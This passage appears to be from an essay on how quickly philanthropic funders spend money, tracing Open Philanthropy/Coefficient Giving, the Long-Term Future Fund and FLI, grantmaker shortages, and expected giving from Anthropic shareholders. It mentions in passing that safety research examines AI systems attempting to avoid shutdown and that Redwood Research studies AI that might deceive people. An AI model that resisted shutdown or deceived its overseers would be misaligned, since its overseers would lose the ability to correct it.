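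Tallinn's pledge worked best as a minimum. It gave grantees some assurance that he would not stop giving in a bad year and left him free to respond to events.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund had no fortune of its own to spend down. In its *May 2021* (2021) report, the fund expected to spend $3 million to $8 million that year, up from $1.4 million in 2020. It had applied to SFF for $1 million to $1.5 million to help fill the gap in its budget, and it hoped for more from other longtermist donors. Tallinn listed the fund among the grantmakers he supported in 2021, so some of its budget came from a donor whose minimum giving depended on the price of Ether.

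The fund was also trying out temporary "guest managers" to help judge applications, so it was adding grantmaking capacity and looking for money at the same time.

Small grants from such a fund can test people before larger donors support them. In the same round, the fund gave $35,000 for independent research by John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment. In 2025 SFF recommended $258,000 for research he led. This is one success picked from many grants, but the simplest models of waiting leave out early returns of this kind.

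A fund without reserves can't choose its bar freely. If it divides its money equally among equally good projects with logarithmic returns, the value of the next dollar, which sets the bar, is proportional to the number of projects divided by the money available. If applications then rise by half and donations fall by a quarter, the bar doubles (1.5 / 0.75 = 2). A foundation could spend some of its capital to soften the change, but a fund that has already paid out its donations has to reject more applicants.

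The Long-Term Future Fund ran short of money in 2023 and had to raise its bar for funding. FTX's collapse had left more people looking for grants, and the fund could not spend the next year's donations early to support them. In 2026 EA Funds announced that it was closing the fund and starting a new one for AI.

Timing models were of little use to the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, who spent nearly everything they received. If the models affected the fund at all, they probably did so by influencing donors. A donor convinced by Trammell might have given to the Patient Philanthropy Fund instead, and one convinced by Cook and Corlouer might have given to the Long-Term Future Fund sooner. But donations and the number of good applications explain the fund's pace of spending well enough without the models.

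### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute kept part of Buterin's 2021 gift as an endowment, so unlike the Long-Term Future Fund, it had to decide how fast to spend. In 2025 the endowment covered part of the institute's $46.2 million in spending.

Under this arrangement, how much the institute draws from its endowment depends on its fundraising as well as its plans. If it spends $46 million and raises $20 million, it draws $26 million. If donations double, the draw falls to $6 million, even if nothing has changed about AI. A timing model would instead start with a budget based on capital, expected income and the chance of AGI.

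With a 5% return and no other income, spending $46.2 million a year would exhaust a $500 million endowment in about 16 years but would never exhaust a $1 billion one. Donations would make the smaller endowment last longer.

Some timing models already existed when the gift arrived, so the institute could have consulted one. In its account of the endowment, however, the institute gives a simpler reason for the 2025 draw: spending exceeded income. The gift explains how the institute could afford that deficit, but not why it chose a budget of $46.2 million rather than $30 million or $80 million. A clearer sign of a model's influence would be a draw that grew as AGI seemed closer, even in years when donations covered the institute's existing work.

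## 2023–2026: Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, hires and speeds up

Open Philanthropy had far more money than any of these three funders, but in 2023 it had too few staff to examine every request that might have met its new, higher bar. It had nearly doubled its staff in 2022 and added over 30 more people by late September 2023, yet its teams for global catastrophic risks, the new name for its longtermist programmes, were still turning down promising requests that nobody had time to investigate (Open Philanthropy 2023). On 29 September it advertised more than 20 jobs in those teams.

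### Grantmaking capacity

A team's yearly spending depends on three things:

yearly spending = grantmakers × grants per grantmaker × average grant

If three people each make 20 grants a year, at $500,000 per grant, they spend $30 million a year, however rich the donor is. To spend $60 million, the team has to double its staff, halve the time it spends on each grant, or make grants of $1 million.

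Open Philanthropy also thought it was probably misallocating tens of millions of dollars that it could have spent better with more hours of work. In its example, a funder investigates a $200,000 grant that it had thought was as good as its last dollar, and correctly finds that the grant is worthless. The funder gains as much as if someone had given it another $200,000. The staff shortage slowed Open Philanthropy's grantmaking and also forced it to ration research, including work on the value of its last dollar that might have shown how many grants to make.

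Technical AI safety had the fewest people. In *New roles on my team*, Cotra (2023) wrote that all three of its original grantmakers had left for other jobs in 2021. Karnofsky then handled the larger grants, and a colleague with other duties handled the smaller ones. Cotra took over in October 2022 and was soon working full time on requests from former FTX grantees. She estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in technical safety grants in 2022, and she had recommended a similar amount by October 2023. She thought the total could easily double with more staff.

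Her figures also show that staff numbers don't set a fixed limit on how much the programme can give. It gave considerably more in 2022 and 2023 than in the several years before, even though it had fewer full-time staff. Organisations that had lost their FTX money already had plans and budgets, so one person could fund a lot of them quickly.

Open Philanthropy caused some of the shortage itself. Luke Muehlhauser had led its grants on AI governance since about 2019, but for several years he was unsure of the team's strategy and didn't want to hire people into jobs that might disappear. In another *AMA*, in October 2023, he called this a mistake and said he wished he had started expanding the team by 2021. MacAskill had argued in 2022 that funders should build capacity before they know they will need it, and Muehlhauser's experience supports that argument.

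Hiring was slow even with money available. The process often took two to three months, and some earlier rounds had ended without a hire. Two staff members who had run hiring rounds said that if the top few candidates had been unavailable, they would have hired far fewer people or nobody. Halfway through the 2023 round, the technical safety jobs had attracted only about 50 applicants. Open Philanthropy based its salaries on those at other large foundations, so it could not match what AI companies paid people with the same skills.

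A new grantmaker could increase spending quickly. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) expected a new recruit to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Some people he had hired during or soon after university had directed a lot of money within 18 months. Finding suitable people and enough experienced managers to supervise them took longer.

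Muehlhauser wrote that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually meant that millions of dollars would sit in an account for another year. A dollar held for a year loses about 9% of its expected value if there is an even chance of AGI within five years, AGI makes money useless, and investments return 5%. A grantmaker who used the year to find a project 10% better would roughly make up for the delay. But the calculation leaves out the value of giving a grantee an extra year to recruit and train people, which may well be worth more than the 9%.

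### Good Ventures nears its spend-down rate

Open Philanthropy grew from just over 100 staff to nearly 150 during 2024. In its review of that year, it reported that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending needed to give away its founders' fortune within their lifetimes. Open Philanthropy had been trying to raise Good Ventures' giving to that level for ten years. With that goal on track, Open Philanthropy began a serious effort to advise other donors, who supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024.

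The review gave no figure for Good Ventures' capital, but later giving totals allow a rough estimate. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), by Alexander Berger, put total giving in 2025 at over $1 billion, more than 50% above 2024. So the 2024 total was about $670 million, of which Good Ventures gave roughly $570 million. Giving that amount every year would use up about $10 billion in 40 to 50 years at a 5% return. If Good Ventures had much more than $10 billion, it was further from its target than the review suggested, or it expected its giving to keep rising.

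The 2024 total was hardly higher than the $650 million of 2022, although Open Philanthropy had nearly doubled its staff in between. This is probably mostly because less money went to GiveWell's recommendations. Open Philanthropy had planned $350 million for them in 2022 and directed $87 million to them in 2024. Without those sums, giving rose from about $300 million to $580 million, almost exactly in line with staff numbers. GiveWell's researchers do most of the work on its recommendations, but Open Philanthropy's staff had to find and judge the other grants themselves. The match may be partly coincidence, but it fits the claim that staff time limited spending.

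In 2024 Good Ventures also decided to stop funding several areas that together had received less than 5% of its yearly grants. These included research on digital minds, the question of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Good Ventures planned to keep increasing its giving in the remaining areas and, by default, not to add new ones.

Moskovitz said he had enough money, but every cause took some of his energy, even when other people did the work, because he felt responsible for the grants and had to answer for them. During the expansion, he said, capital had felt almost unlimited, and everyone had assumed that the other resources were too. He thought AI safety deserved more of those other resources for the time being, and he wanted other donors to share the non-financial burdens.

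None of the published timing models includes a limit on the donor's attention. In Cook and Corlouer's model, for example, a funder with $4 billion can fund anything it has the money for. But Good Ventures left areas it could afford, and more capital would not have changed that decision.

Open Philanthropy provided so much of the funding for AI safety that even small withdrawals affected other organisations. Benjamin Todd described the resulting gaps in January 2025. Even organisations that Good Ventures still supported had trouble finding a second large donor, because so little of the field's money came from anyone else.

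### Catching up on technical safety

Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024. Berger later judged this too slow, and blamed failed attempts to hire senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier grants. Better AI models had since made the research more useful, because researchers could now look for dangerous behaviour in real systems, such as attempts to avoid being shut down, and test ways to prevent it. He thought Open Philanthropy had been slow to take this into account.

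Ord anticipated this kind of change in 2014, when he advised leaving most research until the problem was clearer. If safety research did become much more productive around 2024, it was sensible to hold some money back until then. But a funder that waits for better opportunities has to notice when they arrive and have enough staff to act on them. By Berger's account, Open Philanthropy was late on both.

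In early 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research and planned to give at least $40 million within a few months. Peter Favaloro, who had worked on the global health timing model, led the new team. Before the call opened, Favaloro agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back spending. But when his colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they were somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund.

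The call did much better than that search suggested. The team made more than 200 grants in 2025, totaling $157 million, up from $46 million the year before. It also simplified approval for proposals that came through the call. Mendel (2025), in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, reported that the team had tripled in a year and was making about three times as many grants, with roughly the same spread of impact per dollar. The team still had only three people investigating grants, an average of about $50 million each.

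Mendel spent most of his time trying to get better proposals. One researcher asked him for $10,000 to pay for computing. After several conversations, Mendel gave the researcher and a colleague $1 million for a much larger project, and they later founded a company that develops software for proving that programs work correctly. Someone looking for missed opportunities would have found only the $10,000 request.

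These results bear on Karnofsky's judgement in 2023 that the available grants weren't good enough to justify spending much faster. Two years later, a larger budget and a public invitation brought in many projects that would not have appeared in the ranking he relied on. The team itself judged that quality had held up, before most of the grants had produced results, and the field had changed since 2023. Still, if tripling the budget hardly lowered the value of a grant, Open Philanthropy had been spending too little the year before.

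The table shows how staff and grants grew. The last column includes security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people to work on AI risk) as well as technical research.

| Year | Staff at year's end | Technical AI safety | AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 80 | about $25 million | – |
| 2023 | just over 100 | about $25 million by October | – |
| 2024 | nearly 150 | $46 million | $168 million |
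| 2025 | – | $157 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | – | – | over $1 billion expected |

### Berger on the pace of AI

Open Philanthropy had become Coefficient Giving by the time Berger published his letter on 12 March 2026. Donors other than Good Ventures gave over $200 million of the 2025 total, more than twice as much as in 2024. Good Ventures' giving therefore rose from roughly $570 million to about $800 million, and Berger described Good Ventures as "eager to accelerate". Nearly every fund had a larger budget for 2026, and he planned to hire about 70 more people.

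Berger had spent most of his career there on global health, and had doubted that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed. He wrote that people with short AI timelines had made much better predictions than he had. At the start of each of the previous few years, part of him had expected progress to slow, but it had not. By March 2026 he increasingly thought that fast progress would most likely continue. He cited METR's measurements, which suggested that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete was growing faster, though he noted that extrapolating past trends this way can also produce financial bubbles.

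Berger did not set a budget based on this view. Coefficient Giving would continue to support work that seemed useful in many possible futures, while Claire Zabel built a team to plan for transformative AI arriving within a few years. Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. Grantmakers could renew and expand existing grants, or help start organisations able to use large sums later, which takes far more work per dollar at first. He hoped for growth in 2026 but, if he had to choose, preferred larger growth in 2027 and 2028.

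That preference makes sense for someone who thinks AGI is probably at least several years away, but it is harder to defend for someone who expects AGI in 2027, since a new organisation would have little time to use its larger budget. Coefficient Giving left some of this choice to its individual teams.

Berger used the history of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, to argue for starting organisations. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000, when it was a side project run by some students, and its first cohort had five fellows. By 2026 MATS was training several cohorts of around 100 people a year. Invested at 5%, the $250,000 would have grown to about $350,000 by then. MATS also received much more money after that first grant, and Berger (whose wife works there, as he disclosed) picked it because it succeeded. But one success on this scale can make up for many failures,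 and a model that counts only financial returns leaves it out.

He also wanted staff to focus less on the marginal dollar. Coefficient Giving had long tried to make the next dollar equally valuable in every area, the same principle used in the timing models to compare years. Berger thought that many of its best grants had been far above its funding bar, but were possible only because someone at Coefficient Giving had recruited a founder or helped to set up the organisation. Comparing the weakest grants in each area does not create more opportunities like these.

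### A billion dollars for AI

Berger had been cautious about 2026, but by May Muehlhauser expected Good Ventures to make about $1 billion of AI grants that year. In September, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reported that its commitments to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding were on track to exceed $1 billion, almost six times the 2024 figure. Coefficient Giving had committed $352 million in August alone, as much as in all of 2025.

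Coefficient Giving did this mainly by making larger grants and approving them faster. It had made most of its catastrophic-risk grants of over $20 million that year. A typical grant now needed active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after first talking to the Fields Medal winner Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for an institute he founded to involve leading mathematicians in AI safety.

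Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant was $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that looks for mathematical and experimental evidence that AI systems will do what people intend. Resolution wanted enough researchers and computing power to compete more evenly with the companies building AI. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million was guaranteed and the other $52 million depended on how well Resolution hired and how much computing power it needed. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant.

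That grant was slightly larger than all of the technical safety team's 2025 grants combined. Large grants get around a shortage of grantmakers, but they concentrate the risk. If five of the 200 grants that year proved worthless, the team would have lost perhaps 2% or 3% of its budget, while a worthless grant to Resolution would waste more than the entire 2025 budget. Making a third of the money conditional limits the loss if Resolution can't recruit, but offers less protection if it hires well and the research fails.

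Coefficient Giving also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might deceive people, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If paid in equal yearly amounts, the two grants come to about $58 million a year. Coefficient Giving counts such commitments in the year it makes them, so $1 billion committed in 2026 may not all be spent that year. Part of the growth since 2024 could therefore come from longer grants.

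Finding projects remained difficult. In Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, staff wrote that they received no promising applications for most of the work they wanted to fund, such as policy advice in neglected countries or software to protect AI models from theft. Muehlhauser's team had closed an open call for proposals so that it could spend more time looking for founders itself.

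In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a public search for people to found ambitious AI safety organisations. The project offers founders money, uses talent scouts, pays a bounty to people who refer successful founders, and arranges pitch days with partner organisations. Coefficient Giving compares the organisations it hopes for to the accident investigators and certification bodies that make flying safer. The project addresses the shortage that Favaloro had noticed before the 2025 call, but money alone may not solve it. Many of the people Coefficient Giving hoped to recruit worked at AI companies, some of which paid millions of dollars a year.

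One reader of Muehlhauser's post doubted that a lack of grantmakers could explain the unspent money. The reader named five established organisations, including METR and MATS, and said each could use another $10 million. The reader also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hired temporary evaluators who needed only a month or two to distribute millions. The reader argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same, unless these evaluators did the job badly, in which case the fund should stop using them.

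Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation might have unmet needs because it wanted a wider range of donors, had a useful project that fell below the funding bar, had grown since its last grant, or was waiting for someone to assess it. He also expected his new staff to spend most of their time on strategy and on finding founders, which takes much longer than judging applications. His answer is reasonable, but it means that Coefficient Giving could have spent more with the staff it had. It chose to keep its bar and put its staff's time into projects it thought would do more good.

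### Explaining the increase

All the timing models described so far existed by 2023, and in early 2025 Open Philanthropy was asking the question they were built to answer. Berger called it a central and open question whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster because AI timelines had shortened. He wrote that one major consideration was whether his staff could find good projects that could use the money quickly. He didn't mention a timing model then or in his letter a year later, and none appears in the September 2026 account of the increase.

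That account gave two reasons for speed. Many experts, including the head of the AI and biosecurity programmes, now thought transformative AI might arrive within a few years. Coefficient Giving also expected a wave of new donors and wanted organisations to be ready for their money. An organisation that can at most double in size each year needs at least three years to grow from $10 million to $80 million, so funders who want it to reach that size in 2029 have to start in 2026. Cook and Corlouer had noted that their model left out this effect.

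Growth in Good Ventures' assets cannot explain most of the rise in AI grants. Even if the assets had tripled between 2024 and 2026, AI commitments would still have doubled as a share of them. The donors' wish to spend down their assets doesn't explain the rise either, because Open Philanthropy says they were already giving at close to the necessary rate in 2024.

Part of the growth in AI commitments came from a general increase in giving. Total giving rose by about 50% in 2025. If AI's share had stayed the same, AI commitments would have risen from $168 million to about $250 million. They reached $351 million, so a little over half of that year's increase came from a shift towards AI. In 2026 Coefficient Giving was also greatly expanding its grants for global health and farm animals, and its biosecurity commitments had risen from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million by September.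 A change in AI timelines alone would not obviously lead a funder to do all of this.

Hiring explains the 2025 growth in technical safety grants well, because the team and its grants both tripled. It explains less of the growth in 2026, when AI commitments roughly tripled but Berger's planned 70 hires would have enlarged an organisation of about 150 people by less than half. Each grantmaker must have been committing much more money, by making larger and longer grants and approving them faster.

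Shorter timelines probably affected the pace, since the people in charge named them as a reason and changed their procedures because of them. But in the models, shorter timelines alone would not have produced a sixfold increase. In the standard formula, with a 5% return and η = 1.5, moving from an even chance of AGI within ten years to an even chance within five raises the spending rate by about 70%, from 6.1% to 10.3%. In Cook and Corlouer's medium-difficulty case, bringing the median forward from 2040 to 2030 multiplies spending by 2.5. The actual increase makes more sense if the 2024 budget was also far too low, as Berger had said of technical safety.

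It is unclear which AGI timelines a timing model would have used. In 2023 Open Philanthropy had no agreed view on when AGI would arrive, and its staff were considering regularly surveying senior colleagues to measure how much they disagreed. Cotra, who had produced its main timelines forecast and its first estimate of the value of the last longtermist dollar, left in 2025. So did Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith, who also worked on long-term AI questions. Berger thought Coefficient Giving might need to rebuild a research team to turn such work into grant plans.

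Karnofsky had argued in 2023 for saving money for a "crunch time" close to transformative AI. Coefficient Giving might have sped up because it thought that time had come, or because it no longer saw a need for such a large reserve. These explanations have different implications for 2027, but Coefficient Giving didn't say which applied when it explained the increase. It planned to keep growing as long as it found projects worth funding. It still needs some idea of what the same money could do later to know which projects are worth funding now.

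## 2025–2026: whether to give before the money from AI companies arrives

Most of the new donors Coefficient Giving expected had ties to the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. Their wealth gave other funders a reason to hurry that doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. If a lot more money is coming to the same causes, a dollar given before it arrives may do more good than one given afterwards.

### Pledged, projected and paid

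In January 2026, all seven co-founders of Anthropic promised to give away 80% of their wealth, according to the Slovenian newspaper Delo. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) valued the promise at about $38 billion in March, when the company was worth $380 billion. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and by then the promise was worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

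In February 2026 Anthropic also let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares. They could keep the proceeds, and Transformer reported that buyers were struggling to find sellers. Even after the listing, many of the company's 5,300 employees could not sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relayed estimates by the technology site TechCrunch of what Anthropic and its staff have committed. Anthropic put 5% of its shares, worth about $80 billion at $95 a share, into a Public Benefit Fund. Staff had pledged shares worth perhaps $23 billion. The company had promised to add three shares for each one donated by longer-serving employees and one for each donated by newer employees, which could cost it $53 billion. It is unclear whether the staff pledges include some of the founders' shares, so adding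 the $112 billion to these sums might count some money twice.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that controls a large stake in OpenAI, pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, mentioned the pledge in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a public conversation with Berger in July.

| Money | Amount | Status in November 2026 |
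|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' 80% | $112 billion | Pledged |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | about $80 billion | Shares set aside, $200 million committed |
| Anthropic staff | about $23 billion | Pledged |
| Anthropic's match | about $53 billion | Due if staff donate |
| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion | Promised by the end of 2026 |
| Anthropic's gift to San Francisco | $50 million | Paid |
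| New American philanthropy | about $40 billion a year | Projected |

The projection in the last row is based on an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that the two companies' listings would create about $370 billion of charitable assets. Berger thought $400 billion was reasonable at July 2026 valuations, and spending 10% of that each year would come to $40 billion. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that this would equal four or five Gates Foundations but still be less than 10% of American giving.

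The 10% figure is the weaker of the two inputs. Reich pointed out that even wealthy donors have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year, which would be $4 billion to $6 billion. The 5% minimum for private foundations would produce $20 billion. Many employees may also put their shares into donor-advised funds, which have no required payout and, Reich thought, could hold the money for years. Berger replied that these funds pay out around 20% a year on average, but Reich noted that some accounts could still pay out nothing.

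### What a dollar buys before and after

In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (December 2025), Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project, argued for giving early. He imagined a charity that will receive $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could give it all now or split it evenly between the two years. The second $100,000 would increase this year's funding by 9% but next year's by only 1%.

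How much this matters depends on how fast returns diminish. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar does 8.3 times as much good when the charity has $1.2 million as when it has $10 million. With the flatter curve Open Philanthropy assumed for GiveWell's charities (η = 0.375), it does 2.2 times as much good. Both advantages are far larger than a year's investment return.

Kaufman added that scaling a programme takes time, so early gifts that prepare an organisation to use later money are especially valuable. He also warned that Anthropic might fail, the listing might take years, or its staff might want to fund other things. When he wrote, a prediction market put the median date for the listing at June 2027, and people were discussing a valuation of $300 billion. Anthropic listed seven months before that date, at five times that valuation. Kaufman's household had given away half its income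 since 2014, and in 2025 it drew on savings to give 81%. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, he cited both the coming money and the danger from AI as reasons.

The argument is easiest to work through for global health. Delo reported in August 2026 that the marginal cost of saving a child's life might rise within a few years from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more. Berger considered this good news, presumably because it would mean that donors had already paid for the cheapest ways to save lives. A dollar invested for three years at 5% becomes $1.16. If the cost has tripled by then, $1.16 buys 39% of what a dollar buys today. A donor who waits would need to earn 44% a year to save as many lives.

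The influx of money from AI companies might not come. Suppose the cost either triples or stays at $5,000. The donor who waits then does 39% as much good as giving today would if the cost triples, and 116% as much if it stays the same. Waiting does more good on average only if the chance of tripling is below about 20%.

This calculation assumes that savings earn 5% whatever happens to AI companies. But AI shares will probably do best in the years when new donors drive up the cost of saving a life. If the share price and that cost both triple, a donor who owns the shares loses nothing by waiting. Kaufman's argument is therefore strongest for donors whose savings are in other assets.

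A tripling would also take a great deal of money. On Open Philanthropy's curve of diminishing returns for GiveWell's charities, yearly funding would have to grow about nineteenfold before the next dollar did a third as much good. GiveWell made $418 million of grants in 2025, so it would need nearly $8 billion a year. That is about a fifth of the projected $40 billion, a large share for one part of global health. A tripling would take less money if returns diminish faster than Open Philanthropy assumed, and more if new programmes are discovered.

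Some people tried to make the money available sooner. Manifold's *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* (2025) described a scheme for employees who wanted to donate before they could sell their stock. An outside donor would give an employee cash in exchange for the employee's financial interest in Anthropic stock, which the donor would hold to sell later. The employee could then fund a charity immediately. Anthropic was not very interested at the time.

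### Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for GiveWell

The largest decision that a funder has publicly explained in this way was about bed nets and vaccines, not AI. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, and on 23 July 2026 it raised the commitment to $1 billion.

A calculation did lie behind the December figure, but it compared grants made in the same year. Coefficient Giving wanted its own weakest health grant and GiveWell's to do equal good per dollar, so it needed an exchange rate between the two organisations' estimates. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) explained two revisions. Staff had compared a new sample of grants and raised a correction for differences in method from 1.18 to 1.6. They also raised the share of GiveWell's benefits that come from better health, as opposed to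 income, from 50% to 77%. Coefficient Giving gives health 25% more weight than GiveWell does, so the combined effect was:

(1.6 / 1.18) × (1 + 0.25 × 0.77) / (1 + 0.25 × 0.50) ≈ 1.44

GiveWell's recommendations looked 44% better than before. Good Ventures' assets had also grown by about half since the end of 2023, and it wanted to give faster.

The main reason for the July increase was different. According to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), staff now expected much more future money for global health, both from Good Ventures and from others. They wrote that their modelling generally favoured smoothing funding over time, so that the best opportunities get funded every year. If money will be plentiful in 2028 and scarce in 2026, a funder does more good by moving some of its own spending to 2026. Staff also wanted grantees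 to start growing before the new money arrived.

The standard spending-rate formula can show how strong this effect might be. Let C be the funder's own capital and Y the present value of what other donors will later give to the same cause. If the funder treats the two as one pot, its best spending in the first year is:

x₀ = (r − g) × (C + Y)

A funder with $1 billion for health and a best spending rate of 9%, the figure Open Philanthropy reported in 2021, should spend $90 million if it is the only funder. If it expects others to add $3 billion, it should spend 9% of the combined $4 billion, or $360 million, all from its own $1 billion because the other money hasn't arrived yet. It would then run down its own capital quickly and rely on the others to take over.

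Coefficient Giving described the increase as a bet that other donors would take over. It called the increase a one-off surge that might prove mistaken, because the expected money depended on "some extremely volatile assets". AI progress was a secondary reason. If transformative AI goes well, it could make the world so rich that far fewer people need help, which favours spending a health budget sooner. Coefficient Giving also deferred more than before to Good Ventures' long-standing wish to spend faster.

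The change was abrupt. In June, BusinessDay's *The money is changing. Africa’s institutions should be ready for it* had reported that Coefficient Giving expected its total giving to grow by half in 2026. The extra $825 million for GiveWell alone was more than that increase.

Coefficient Giving lowered its health bar from about 2,000x to 1,000x, so it would now pay $100 to save a year of healthy life instead of $50. By its exchange rate, the new bar equals 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark. GiveWell had already cut its own threshold from 8 times the benchmark to 6. On the curve with η = 0.375, growth from $418 million of grants to $1 billion would lower the threshold from 8 to 5.8, close to GiveWell's 6. Reaching 4.5 would take about $1.9 billion a year, so even the new commitment probably left GiveWell's weakest grants better than Coefficient Giving's. This match doesn't mean that anyone used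 the curve to arrive at $1 billion. GiveWell made its cut before the announcement, and says it sets the threshold where it expects to be able to fund everything above it.

Some of the money also may not reach charities in 2026. GiveWell reported in *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that its research team had grown from 38 to 79 people in two years and that it expected to make about $1 billion of grants in 2026, perhaps more. Other donors gave it $307 million in 2024. If they gave as much in 2026, GiveWell might have $300 million left over at the end of the year. Part of the surge could then be savings moved from one organisation to another, as part of the 2021 increase was.

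Critics raised two other objections. *Eric Dalva's Quick takes* argued that donations to AI, biosecurity and several other causes would do much more good over ten years than donations to global health. Smoothing money across years within a cause doesn't answer this, because it takes the division between causes as given. The EA Forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, written by someone who runs another global health fund, called the gift excellent but pointed out that GiveWell and Coefficient Giving now depended on the same volatile source of money.

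### Does AI safety get more expensive too?

In global health, new donors use up cheap opportunities that already exist, such as providing bed nets to the limited number of children without them. But many of the AI safety opportunities that donors will want to fund in 2028 don't exist yet, and whether they exist by then depends partly on grants made now.

80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimated that philanthropists had given AI safety less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026, and that the field could soon receive that much every year. Suppose yearly funding grows fivefold and returns are logarithmic. An extra dollar would then do a fifth as much good as it does today if the number of good projects stays the same, and three-fifths as much if the number triples. If the number of projects also grows fivefold, an extra dollar would do as much good as it does now, so the growth in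 funding would give donors no reason to give sooner.

So Kaufman's argument holds for AI safety only if money grows faster than the number of projects. That seems likely for the first year or two after staff can sell, because founding an organisation and hiring researchers take longer than selling shares. It is much less certain for 2030.

Grants that help start projects are an exception, because they become more valuable if much more money is coming. If a $1 million grant in 2026 helps start an organisation that can later use $20 million 10% better than the next-best project, it adds the equivalent of $2 million of later giving, besides whatever the organisation achieves in the meantime. Some of these opportunities also expire. 80,000 Hours described two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other job offers. Coefficient Giving gave them seed funding in time to start an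 organisation, and a grantmaker there thought a slower decision would probably have lost them.

According to Transformer, Anthropic's staff were unlikely to give much to groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. If so, new money from Anthropic donors should not make a dollar given to these groups much less useful in 2028 than in 2026.

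In politics, additional money might even do harm. In *The Flood*, Leicht argued that AI safety had only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington, most of which followed the same strategy. With so few choices, new donors might overfund that strategy and provoke a backlash, or give nothing. He wanted people to build a wider range of organisations before the money came. His reasoning supports spending early on new groups, but not on simply enlarging existing ones.

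### Reasons to keep some money back

Hazell (2026) guessed in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people in the world made AI safety grants. If the field had $5 billion a year to spend, 60 people would each have to direct about $83 million a year. Muehlhauser expected a new recruit to direct $30 million to $100 million a year, and at that rate the field would need roughly 50 to 170 grantmakers.

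This shortage is a weaker reason to wait than it first appears, because a funder that saves its money until 2028 will still need grantmakers then and will have to compete for them with Anthropic's donors. Waiting helps only if the next grant made today would be chosen so poorly that the delay is worth it, or if the funder uses the time to train grantmakers. 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, recommended grantmaking as a career partly because so much money might otherwise take years to spend.

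A stronger reason to save is that money may soon buy research directly from AI systems. Karnofsky had wanted a reserve for a "crunch time" when it would be clearer what to do, and buying AI labour would be an obvious use for it. If there is an even chance of AGI within five years, and money becomes useless once AGI arrives, a dollar invested for three years at 5% is worth 76 cents in expectation. Saving is then better if a dollar will buy more than 1.31 times as much safety research in three years as it does today. For that, AI systems would have to cut the price of research by about 24%, which is modest by the standards of recent AI progress.

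But the donors who arrive in 2027 and 2028 will be able to pay for AI labour as well. If their money cuts the value of the next dollar to a quarter, a dollar would have to buy 5.2 times as much research to justify the wait. Returns might diminish more slowly with AI labour, since buying more computing time doesn't require another founder. Even so, funders with cash in 2026 have less need for a large reserve if others will soon have one. This resembles Trammell's equilibrium, in which the less patient funder spends first, but here the later funders are waiting largely because they can't sell their shares yet.

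Some people who expect AI labour to matter want funders to spend more soon rather than save for it. In *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research urged funders to support work that could usefully spend $100 million or more on automated research. The author wanted the whole field to spend between $1 billion and $50 billion a year within two to three years, and thought funders had been far too conservative for the previous five years.

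The remaining reason for a reserve is that the expected money may never come. If a donor has $1 million to divide between this year and a later one, for a project with logarithmic returns and no other supporters, the donor should give half in each year, ignoring interest. If other people are certain to give $2 million later, the donor should give everything now. But if they are equally likely to give $4 million or nothing, the donor should give only 65% now, although the expected amount is still $2 million, because the reserve is worth a lot if nobody else gives. With the flatter returns that Open Philanthropy assumed for GiveWell's charities, the share to give now in this uncertain case rises to 74%. Giving more now because uncertain money is expected later is therefore safer in global health than in a field where returns diminish quickly.

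### Safety funding and AI share prices

Anthropic's valuation rose almost sixteenfold, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). If the valuation later fell by half from the listing price, the founders' pledge would be worth $56 billion less, a loss greater than all the wealth that Todd counted for effective altruism's causes in 2021.

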